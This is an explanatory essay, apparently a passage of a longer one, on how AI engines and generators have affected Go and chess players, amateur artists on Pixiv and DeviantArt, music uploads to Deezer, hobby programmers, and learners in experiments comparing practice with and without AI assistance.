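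In South Korea, the AlphaGo match at first drew more people to Go. HeraldK's *AI battle sparks Go wave in Korea* describes a teacher in Seoul who was getting many more calls and visits, especially from preschool girls. In a similar anecdote, a user in the forum thread *Baduk in Korea?* wrote that the number of people on a Go server jumped from about 1,200 to over 1,600 within a day of the first AlphaGo announcement, and that about half of the newcomers seemed to have stayed.

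A television drama had much the same effect in 2023. After *The Glory*, whose heroine uses Go in a revenge plot, children turned up at Go schools and middle-aged viewers got their old boards out of storage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Song Hye-kyo's Go, the Lingering Echo Amidst Swirling Pollen*. A year later, the same article described Korean Go as still in winter, so neither boost seems to have lasted. Korean Go might be doing even worse without public money. The government has spent 30 billion won on it over nine years, with little evidence of what the spending achieved, according to 정 (2026), in *바둑에 9년간 300억 정부 예산 투입…성과는 ‘깜깜이’*.

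Chess boomed in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, chess streamers found large audiences, and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy. These happened within months of one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The number of accounts on chess sites also overstates the number of players, because people open several accounts or abandon them. Still, the newcomers almost certainly knew that computers play better, since Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov 23 years earlier, and this didn't stop them from taking up the game.

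### What happened to skill

Players may not consult an engine during a tournament game, so these games are a ready-made test of unaided performance.

The earliest evidence comes from the chess computers that went on sale in the late 1970s. Western players could buy them, but players in the Soviet Union could not, because microchips were scarce there. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference to study more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Players with access to the computers improved, apparently because the computers could substitute for human training partners, who were hard to find. But the computers did not make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them did not learn to exploit those.

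Soviet and Western players trained very differently, though, so they might have improved at different rates anyway. The machines were also much weaker than the top players of the time, so the study shows the value of an opponent who is always available but provides little evidence about learning from one that nobody can beat.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each position, a strong program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move they made and after the program's preferred move. If those chances were 52% and 55% (invented numbers), the player had given away three percentage points. The study generated 58 billion game patterns to make these comparisons. Professionals made significantly better moves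 after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves became better.

Memorising the program's usual openings may explain some of the improvement in Go players' first 20 moves, but it can't explain why their later moves improved too. Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose after move 20, up to about move 50. By about move 20, the position is nearly always one that neither player has seen before, so there is no memorised answer.

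The timing suggests that professional Go players learned more from analysis tools than from watching AlphaGo. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the gap between human and machine moves hardly changed in the months after AlphaGo's debut, but narrowed once open-source programs and analysis tools were available. AlphaGo's games showed professionals that better moves existed, but with the new tools they could analyze positions from their own games. This is complement use, in which the player chooses a move and the engine then checks it. Play improved only in the first 50 moves, with no obvious change between moves 51 and 140. This may be because opening ideas carry over from one game to the next more easily than the details of a complicated fight.

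A program is an imperfect judge, though, because a player who adopts its preferences will score better even if no human opponent could have punished the old move. Rendu (2023), in *Go players should not trust AI win rate*, warns players against relying on this kind of number in their own analysis. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) explains that a chess engine may rate a position as winning because it can calculate a series of best moves, but a person who misses one of them may lose. The professionals' practical strength may therefore have grown less than their scores indicate. Shin Jin-seo's two wins are a small piece of evidence that the improvement is real, because they don't depend on how a program rates individual moves.

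People disagree about whether engines help the best players most. Lee Sedol said in a lecture that AI had widened the gap between top players and others because top players use it better, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). He also described the difference between his own strength and Shin Jin-seo's as "heaven and earth" (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). Few people are better placed to judge, but this is his impression, not a measurement. Weaker players might gain more, since they have more mistakes for an engine to correct. Nobody seems to have measured whether ordinary amateurs, who play a few games a week and rarely enter tournaments, have got better or worse.

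*Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a survey in which 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced the differences in style between chess players. Play in either game could become more uniform even as new moves become more common, as they have in Go. If every professional learns the same new opening from the same program, their moves are new compared with the past but very similar to one another's.

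### Why people kept playing

In the first section's model, engines left most of the reasons to play intact. A won game is not a product that anybody else needs, so a machine can't supply it more cheaply. The audience mostly wants to watch people compete. Engines also make learning easier by taking the place of an opponent or teacher, as the AI tutor did for the would-be guitarist. Someone in a village without a chess club can now practise against an engine at any hour.

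The ban on engines in tournaments matters too. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in ordinary tournaments, in "centaur" tournaments, where a person plays with an engine's help, and in tournaments between engines. They found that once players could use engines, their traditional chess skill no longer gave them a competitive advantage.

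Centaur chess, in which a person and an engine play as a team, made sense at first because the engine calculated and the person supplied the strategy. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) explains that this division of labour made less sense as engines grew much stronger. It also points out that a person playing better with an engine doesn't show that the pair plays better than the engine alone. If all serious chess were centaur chess, an ambitious teenager would have much less reason to spend years studying endgames.

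Other activities have similar protection. People still run races although cars are faster, and they compete at crosswords and at memorising packs of cards. Some programming contests ban AI. Orienteers find their way between checkpoints with a map and compass. The sport forbids satellite navigation, so they still practise a skill that many drivers have stopped using.

The comparison with drivers also shows that contests can do little to protect skills. Orienteering has not preserved the navigation skills of people who just want to get to work, and few people learned long division to win a competition. Most people learned these skills because they needed the result. Drawing is in between. Many people draw because they enjoy it, but other people see only the finished picture, which doesn't show who made it. A drawing club could have its members work together in one room so they can see who is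 drawing, just as a choir's audience can see who is singing. Someone who draws alone and posts the results online doesn't have this protection.

### Cheating and the loss of a purpose

A ban on engine help works only if people can enforce it. Any phone can now run an engine that would beat the world champion, and an online player may have nobody watching. Cheats don't need an engine for every move, and consulting one for only a few leaves much less evidence than copying a whole game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) addresses this harder case.

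Suspicion of cheating can do damage even when nobody has cheated. The same paper cites a 2024 statistical article about a single dispute between former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. If players can no longer trust that they lost to a person, online chess loses some of what protected it from machines. In-person tournaments are safer because organisers can search and watch players, but most amateurs don't play in them.

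Lee Sedol's retirement from professional Go in 2019 shows a loss that no rule against engines could have prevented. 연 (2026), in *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*, reports that his retirement had a lot to do with how AI had changed what it meant to be a Go professional. Lee had taken it for granted that a player like him would advance the technique of the game or take it in a new direction.

For Lee, then, Go did have a product, which was new knowledge about how to play. AlphaGo and its successors made that knowledge abundant. He could still have competed against people on equal terms, as Shin Jin-seo does, but winning seems to have been only part of what he wanted. Most amateurs never expected to discover anything about Go, so they had less to lose in this respect than a top player did.

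## AI-generated work and amateur creators

No one monitors how people make the drawings, songs or code they post online, and since 2022 their work has appeared alongside AI-generated work that costs almost nothing to produce. The best evidence on how they responded comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site for art in the style of anime (animation) and manga (comics). Pixiv had more than 100 million registered users by 2024, ranging from beginners to professionals, so its data cover amateurs much better than studies of art markets do.

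### The Pixiv study

On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan released the NovelAI image generator, which was very good at anime-style pictures and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. The generator was less suited to comics than to single illustrations because details such as a character's shirt buttons could change from one picture to the next.

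Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference for a difference-in-differences estimate, with comic artists as the less exposed group. Using data on every post on the site, they classified everyone who had posted before the launch by what they mostly posted, then followed the resulting 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists until March 2023. The two groups' uploads had not diverged significantly in the eight months before the launch.

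Illustrators then posted 10.1% less, relative to comic artists. The standard error implies a 95% range of about 5% to 15%.

| Illustrators | Change in monthly uploads |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Non-commercial | −9.4% |
| Commercial | −14.3% |
| Most active 1% | about −15% |
| Rest of the more active half | −7% to −10% |
| Least active half | about +7% |

Illustrators count as commercial if more than half of their posts before the launch linked to a site where people could pay for their work. Only 2.3% met this definition. The non-commercial figure is therefore the closest thing to an estimate for amateurs, although that group must include some professionals who use Pixiv as a portfolio.

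The overall average counts posts, not people, so the heaviest posters strongly influence it. The median illustrator posted about one picture a month, while the top 1% posted more than ten. The rise in the least active half may matter as much to the number of people who practise as the average fall does. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with first sketches or details, but they could not tell whether an artist had used AI unless the picture carried Pixiv's AI label.

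Only 0.49% of existing illustrators posted mostly AI pictures after the launch, and newcomers posted about 90% of the AI-generated work. The study is therefore mostly about people who kept drawing while newcomers added large numbers of AI pictures to the site.

### What the upload counts miss

The data stop in March 2023 because Pixiv changed its rules that May, restricting mass uploads and letting viewers filter AI work differently. Six months is a short time to observe whether people give up a hobby. Image generators have also improved a great deal since then, including at keeping a character consistent from panel to panel, so comics would no longer be as good a comparison.

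The study also misses people who gave up completely. Kim and colleagues kept each artist in the data only from their first post to their last. Someone who posted every month until November 2022 and then quit drops out of the sample instead of counting as posting nothing from December onwards. If illustrators quit more often than comic artists did, the true fall was larger than 10.1%.

Upload counts also don't directly measure practice, since an illustrator who posts half as much may be drawing just as much and showing the work to friends. The fall in uploads on Pixiv is good evidence that AI reduced the sharing of hand-made illustrations, but weaker evidence that it reduced drawing.

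### Why illustrators posted less

Artists might cut back because fewer people look at their pictures or because the pictures no longer earn them money. Some are protesting against companies that trained AI on their work without asking. Others may feel there is no longer much point in making pictures. These causes can overlap, but they would leave different evidence and affect practice differently.

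| Cause | What one would expect to see | Likely effect on practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lost attention | Fewer views or bookmarks per picture, and larger falls where AI competes most | Less practice among people who draw partly for an audience |
| Lost income | Larger falls among people who sell their work | Less practice among professionals and people hoping to become professionals |
| Protest over training data | Falls on the offending site but not elsewhere | Possibly none |
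| Loss of purpose | People stop although their audience and income are intact | Less practice, perhaps permanently |

Pixiv's bookmarks are good evidence of lost attention. Users bookmark a picture to save it to their collection, and the site records when they do. After the launch, new bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics. Viewers also bookmarked the AI illustrations, which got an average of 63 bookmarks a month in their first few months online, compared with 75 for other illustrations.

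Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art, so Kim and colleagues could also compare franchises, such as Pokémon and the video game *Genshin Impact*. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations by newcomers after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. Their fitted lines imply that bookmarks per picture fell about 45% further in franchises where this ratio was 0.5 than in those where it was zero. Uploads fell only about 7% further, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.075).

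If lost attention was the main cause, illustrators did not react very strongly to it. They lost nearly a third of their bookmarks per picture and posted about a tenth less, while contributors to Chinese Wikipedia cut their contributions by over 40% when a block removed much of their audience. Illustrators whose usual subjects attracted the most AI work also adapted by starting to avoid the search labels common on AI posts and drawing from slightly more franchises.

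The 14.3% fall in uploads by commercial illustrators is hard to interpret as evidence of lost income because it is measured against commercial comic artists. Their uploads grew by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists, perhaps because comic fairs were returning after the pandemic. Relative to non-commercial illustrators, commercial illustrators' uploads rose by about 6%, so they did not cut back more than hobbyists did.

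The attention artists still get may also be less pleasant. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), an illustrator says that people online now look at art less to enjoy it and more to work out whether AI made it. Another artist, afraid of false accusations, records the making of most pieces as proof. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes communities for commissioned art where artists suspected of using AI draw live to clear themselves. Live drawing offers a safeguard similar to supervision at chess tournaments, but it also makes a quiet hobby more stressful.

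### Protest on DeviantArt

DeviantArt, a large art site, introduced its own image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. Many artists were furious to discover that their work would be available for AI training by default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2025) compared 4,388 digital artists who did not use AI with 559 who made crafts such as jewellery, dolls and cross stitch. The digital artists posted 21% less on the site, relative to the craft artists, in data that run to the end of 2023.

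Lin also checked whether these artists posted less elsewhere, using the 1,467 who had a professional or business account on Instagram. The digital artists among them posted about 24% less on DeviantArt, while their Instagram posts fell by an estimated 6%, which was not statistically significant. Lin concludes that the artists were still producing as much but sharing less of it on DeviantArt.

That is probably right for many of them, but the Instagram figure is too imprecise to prove it. Its standard error is consistent with anything from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%, so production may have dropped somewhat too. The 21% depends partly on a few artists with very many posts, and it shrinks to 14% when Lin caps extreme values.

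Views and favourites per picture hardly changed on DeviantArt, so lost attention does not explain the fall in posting there. Lin instead suspects anger or fear of future competition. Anger fits better with people posting less on DeviantArt but about as much on another site. However, artists who fear that a generator will copy their style also have a reason to keep their pictures away from the company that runs the generator.

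Some of the fall on Pixiv may also have come from artists withholding work, since Kim and colleagues could not see what people posted elsewhere. But NovelAI belonged to another company, so Pixiv's artists had less reason to punish the site. The artists Lin studied were also unusual, because all had appeared in DeviantArt's daily featured section. Kim and colleagues argue that studies of popular and productive artists overstate the average effect, and the most active artists on Pixiv did cut back most.

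Beginners share some of these objections. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), an interview study, some novices objected to AI companies using artists' work without permission or payment, and others to the environmental harm. Such people are unlikely to let AI draw for them, but they may also refuse to learn from it. Their reasons for drawing had little to do with needing a picture. One enjoyed drawing old toys because it was calming, and another liked Art Fight, an online event each July in which artists draw their own versions of one another's work.

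### People who sell pictures

Income matters less to amateurs by definition, but the hope of a career keeps some of them practising. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. Payments to artists can be tiny. In one of their examples, a customer pays $30 a month for ten images, and the artist gets $1 for each.

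In December 2022 the marketplace began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but not in its "editorial" category, which includes pictures of real brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare searches for things like "tennis ball" with searches for brands such as Starbucks.

The number of active sellers rose by 88% and the number of new images by 78%, but the number of sellers who didn't use AI fell by about 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, so buyers wanted the new images, but sales of non-AI images fell substantially. The comparison may exaggerate these declines, because a photographer who switched from tennis balls to coffee shops would lower the first group's numbers and raise the second's.

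The average quality of the remaining non-AI images rose, which Goldberg and Lam take as a sign that weaker artists were leaving. They measured quality with a model that predicts whether an image will sell, so the measure does not capture artistic skill. Still, beginners presumably made many of the less saleable pictures, and they can no longer earn much of a first income in this market. Non-AI artists did better with pictures of people, which sellers can offer only with a signed release from the person shown.

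Effects on artists' overall pay are much less clear. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, compared American artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to AI and found little sign of falling earnings through 2023. Employment grew more slowly in the exposed occupations in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis. Makridis measured exposure by what language models can do, so the results may not capture the effect of image generators on illustrators well.

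Artists themselves are gloomier. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, 61% of about 360 respondents reported disruption to their employment or business. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, so the share among all artists may be lower. A teenager deciding whether to take drawing seriously is more likely to hear about artists losing work than to read wage statistics, and may be discouraged even if average pay has not fallen.

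### Music that few people hear

AI-generated work has flooded music streaming much more than it had flooded Pixiv by 2023, but listeners have barely noticed. The French streaming service Deezer has used a tool to detect fully AI-generated tracks since early 2025. The table combines figures from Engadget's *Deezer reports 18 percent of the music uploaded to its service*, Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), a later Deezer release (2025), Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two. In April 2025, for example, 20,000 tracks were 18% of a total of about 111,000, which leaves 91,000.

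| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | about 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | unknown |

AI uploads more than quadrupled, with no clear fall in uploads of other music. The calculation is rough, and the dip in September 2025 may not be real. A month earlier, Michigan Public (2025) reported almost the same number of AI tracks but put them at only about 20% of uploads, which would imply about 120,000 other tracks. Deezer's tool also recognises only certain generators, so some of the "other" tracks may be AI-generated. The other uploads come from professionals as well as amateurs, and there is no comparison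 group to show how many there would have been without AI.

The figures for listening are more reassuring. Wendel reports that fully AI-generated tracks get only 1–3% of streams, and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters use bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. If the 85% rate applied to all streams of AI tracks, genuine plays of those tracks would make up less than half a percent of total streams. Deezer's head of research told Michigan Public that his team had looked for a new musical scene or a generational change behind the uploads, and had mostly found spam.

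AI tracks probably get few plays on Deezer because the service leaves them out of its recommendations and playlists, rather than because people can hear the difference. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned, 97% could not pick out the AI music when they heard two AI songs and one by people. On Pixiv, where AI pictures competed with human ones for the same viewers, they got nearly as many bookmarks per picture. A platform's rules can apparently do a lot to protect the audience for human work, though Deezer has an interest in advertising its own detection tool.

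### Hobbies that AI can finish

Amateur programmers have had a different problem, because AI can sometimes finish the project they were enjoying. One example is decompilation, in which hobbyists work backwards from a video game's machine code to write readable source code. In "matching" decompilation, their code has to produce exactly the same program as the original. A game of moderate size used to take several active volunteers years.

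The website decomp.dev tracked the progress of these projects. On 15 October 2026 its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that the site was closing. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) quotes Encounter's explanation that the progress bars had kept volunteers going "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort". Encounter said the bars had since turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to see AI make the number go up.

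VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Encounter's announcement said AI can speed up the work considerably when people use it properly. Encounter objected to people who copied a half-finished project, had AI complete it and gave nothing back to the volunteers. Encounter also objected to people calling quick AI-made PC versions of games "decompilation". Many hobbyists wanted to learn how a game they loved worked, but someone can now use AI to produce a playable version without understanding any of its code.

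This is the clearest case of lost purpose among amateurs, and it resembles Lee Sedol's reason for leaving professional Go. Decompilation is also more vulnerable than drawing, because each game needs decompiling only once. Many people can draw the same Pokémon and each make a new picture, but once an AI has decompiled a game, volunteers can only repeat its work. Some may still do it for the challenge.

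It is still one administrator's account of one website. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* notes that the site dates only from 2024 and that only the public index is closing. The projects can continue without it, and nobody has counted how many volunteers have left. Hobby sites also close for ordinary reasons. ROMhacking.net, where people shared modified versions of old games, wound down in 2024 after nearly 20 years. Gizmodo's *A 20-Year-Old Rom Site Is Shutting Down* attributes this to burnout and legal pressure.

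Advent of Code, another popular event for programmers, changed its rules and survived. It publishes puzzles every December, and until 2024 a global leaderboard ranked the fastest solvers. The 2025 event had 12 days of puzzles instead of 25 and no global leaderboard. sudo-ers' *Advent of Code 2025*, a participant's blog post, says that the organiser, Eric Wastl, found the leaderboard very stressful because people took it too seriously, and some went as far as using AI. The shorter schedule seems unrelated to AI. According to Advent of Code, writing the puzzles takes up a lot of Wastl's free time, and he needed a change after ten years.

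Removing the global leaderboard took away the part of the event that AI could easily spoil. People who like solving puzzles can still solve them, and the 2026 event is running now, again without one. People who raced against strangers lost the most, since they can no longer see how they rank worldwide.

Other communities have banned AI content outright. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content* (2026) compares Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites that did this with similar sites that didn't. As the title indicates, the bans both helped and harmed the exchange of knowledge.

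Loss of purpose can also affect people who accept AI. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed a group of Chinese digital painters from 2022. Their average score for the use of AI in creative work rose from 1.2 in 2022 to 8.1 in 2024, and they became much keener to learn how to use it. Later, they began to doubt the meaning of their work and their own worth. They had not lost their audience or refused the tool, so a survey measuring only artists' approval of AI would have missed these doubts.

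### People who start making things because of AI

AI has also led many people to start making things. In the six months after NovelAI launched, 23,145 people who posted mostly AI illustrations joined Pixiv. Many had presumably wanted pictures of their favourite characters for years but could not draw them. They increased participation, much like the families in Marseille who could suddenly afford a portrait.

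It is less clear that they are learning to draw. They posted about 15 pictures a month on average, roughly ten times as many as existing illustrators, and about 99% of their pictures were AI-generated. Choosing a subject and picking the best of many results takes some judgement, as photography does. But if generating pictures had quickly led people to start drawing, more hand-made drawings should have appeared among their posts. Six months may be too short to see this, though, and beginners often hide their first attempts.

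Over the same period, 109,495 new illustrators joined who posted mostly non-AI work, nearly five for every newcomer who relied on AI. So the generator didn't stop people from starting to post their own drawings. But Kim and colleagues do not report how many joined in earlier six-month periods, so it is unclear whether the generator put some beginners off. Most of what is known about AI and amateur art concerns people who had already started.

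The programmers' site Stack Overflow offers some evidence on beginners who take on a harder role. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* found that after ChatGPT's release, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, while regular answerers answered less. The first group's answers also became more similar to AI-generated ones. Some of these people may have learned enough from a chatbot to help others, while others may have pasted in what it wrote. The number of answers doesn't show how many people did each.

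In 2026, a few months before decomp.dev closed, jackpriceburns described in *Show HN* decompiling *Star Fox Adventures*, a favourite childhood game, after starting with no experience of decompilation and almost none of the programming languages involved. Good learning materials were hard to find, so in their free time they built Decomp Academy, which teaches others to turn a game's machine instructions back into code.

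## Learning a skill with AI assistance

Someone learning programming or algebra can ask AI to explain the next step (the complement use from the first section) or to do the whole exercise (the substitute use). Both kinds of learner can hand in the same correct work while they have the AI, because it supplies whatever they don't know.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) expresses the difference in a short formula. A learner's unaided skill *z* depends on practice effort *e* and AI use *a*:

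$$z = L(e, a), \qquad L(0, a) = 0$$

The second part means that a learner who makes no effort gains no skill, however much AI they use. Yao also assumes that using more AI makes practice more productive for learners who do make an effort. The first assumption is surely too strict, since people can learn something from reading a finished solution. Experiments that take the AI away can measure how much they learn.

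### What happens when the help stops

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

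The classes differed only in how they practised. One group had just their notes and textbook. A second also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A third had a GPT-4 tutor that worked from the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, with instructions to give hints instead of answers.

Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than in the classes without AI. On the exam, the tutor group scored about the same as those classes, but the chatbot group scored 17% lower, with about 27% of the marks instead of about 32%. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 3% to 30% for that relative difference.

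The chatbot was often wrong, which could have misled the pupils. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues asked it this ten times for each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. But its errors reduced practice scores much more than scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main cause of the lower exam scores was that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch and did not engage with the problems. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so they are less likely to mislead pupils, but pupils can also rely on them more for answers.

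Much briefer use of AI can also have an effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first two, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had each solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 11 or 12 problems, they lost the assistant without warning and had three more to solve. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

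Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software developers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, and they had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The table gives the average scores on the final tests.

| Test without AI | Practised without AI | Practised with AI |
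|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | 32% | 27% |
| School mathematics, hint-giving tutor | 32% | 32% |
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% |
| New programming library | 67% | 50% |

The scores in the last row come from a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap is 17 percentage points, much larger than the Turkish study's 17% drop, although people often quote both as "17% lower". (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points.) The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. They trailed the others most on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was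 probably good practice.

The gap in the first fractions experiment is too large because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept weak participants whom the AI had helped. In the second experiment, they used a test before the practice to decide whom to exclude, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

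### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem. Pay was fixed and wrong answers weren't penalized, so skipping is a reasonable measure of giving up. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, and the others skipped 11%. The figures were 8% and 1% in the reading experiment. In the second fractions experiment they were 10% and 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the evidence on persistence is weaker than the evidence on scores.

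These adults missed some practice, and some were apparently less willing to try, but they can't have forgotten how to add fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's idea of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. Irritation at losing the AI could also have contributed. In the second and third experiments the other group lost a sidebar too, but it contained only old solutions or general test tips, so losing it wouldn't have bothered them much.

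For amateurs, a loss of motivation could matter more than a few lost marks. *The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) cites four experiments by Wu and colleagues with 3,562 people doing professional tasks. Working with AI improved their output, but this did not consistently carry over to later work alone, and participants reported more boredom and less intrinsic motivation. This is evidence against the first section's assumption that AI does not affect enjoyment. However, the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study reported enjoying the task a good deal whether or not they had AI.

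All the tests in the table came within minutes of the practice, so they don't show whether the losses last. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, using millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. To estimate AI's effect, it uses differences in how easily AI can answer the problems and in whether pupils work under supervision. It concludes that AI reduced both the time pupils spent on problems and what they learned from them. Nobody assigned these pupils to use AI, but the result suggests that the experimental findings also apply to ordinary schoolwork.

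### How people used the help

The averages combine people who used AI in different ways. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the developers in their study and found six patterns of AI use.

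| How the developers used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
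| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The first and fourth rows show that it is hard to judge from the finished work how much a developer learned. Both groups had the AI write their code, but the developers who then asked questions about it scored more than twice as high on the quiz. The size of the difference means very little, though, because one group had only two people and the other had four.

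People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations protects learning. Liu and colleagues' data show how misleading comparisons between self-selected groups can be. Among people given the assistant, the 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had one. Both groups had practised without help, so the AI is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, people who choose not to use an available assistant are unusually keen or confident. The non-users had not scored significantly better on the three easy questions at the start, so this short pretest did not detect the difference between the groups.

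The same kind of selection could make asking for answers look more harmful than it is. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, a developer who asked the AI to fix the code fifteen times may have been struggling from the beginning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a study using logic puzzles, has the same problem. In its 2026 results, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86.

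The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 people an AI assistant and then tested everyone under supervision without it. Access raised scores by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains without it. If how people use the assistant matters as much as this suggests, an experiment's average result depends partly on how many participants ask for explanations. That could also be why Lehmann and colleagues, whose study is discussed in the first section, found no overall effect.

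Of these studies, only the Turkish experiment assigned people to different kinds of help. It shows that the tool's design matters, but not which feature made the difference, because the tutor both gave hints and had the correct solutions.

### Years of practice on Codeforces

A few minutes or hours of AI use can't show the effects of training with it for years. Yao looked for these long-term effects in the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Anyone can practise there, and its rated contests are online and unsupervised. Codeforces banned AI from contests in September 2024 but does not enforce the ban.

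The records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred AI use from three signs: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer retries within half an hour of a failure. A programmer working without AI typically submits a solution, finds a bug and tries again. One who submits AI-written code may succeed on the first attempt or, if the code fails, be unable to fix it quickly.

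Yao also identified 2,480 users who had got through qualifying rounds to reach the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics. Both contests bar contestants from bringing their own devices or getting outside help, which rules out AI.

Among the other users, those with a stronger AI-style pattern after ChatGPT's release gained less in the site's ratings. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. The association was close to zero for users whose first rated contest was before 2019 and strongest for those whose first was after June 2021, when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot came out. Among the finalists, the association was not significant.

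For the collegiate contest, Yao measured how far each finalist's practice had shifted towards the AI-style pattern. Among the 67 finalists who had started competing after Copilot's release, a larger shift was associated with a better team score in a contest without AI (p = 0.055). There was stronger evidence that this association differed from the one among finalists who had started before 2019 (p = 0.028), but the difference was small. Yao estimates it at about 0.16 more problems solved for each standard deviation of shift, compared with an average of 4.8 problems solved.

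Yao's explanation is selection. Suppose 100 programmers use AI heavily, 80 to avoid the work and 20 to learn faster (invented numbers). A qualifying round without AI eliminates the 80 and lets most of the 20 through. Anyone looking only at the finalists would conclude that heavy AI use makes good programmers, even though it left 80 of the 100 unable to qualify. On an open site, all 100 remain, so heavy use is associated with slower progress.

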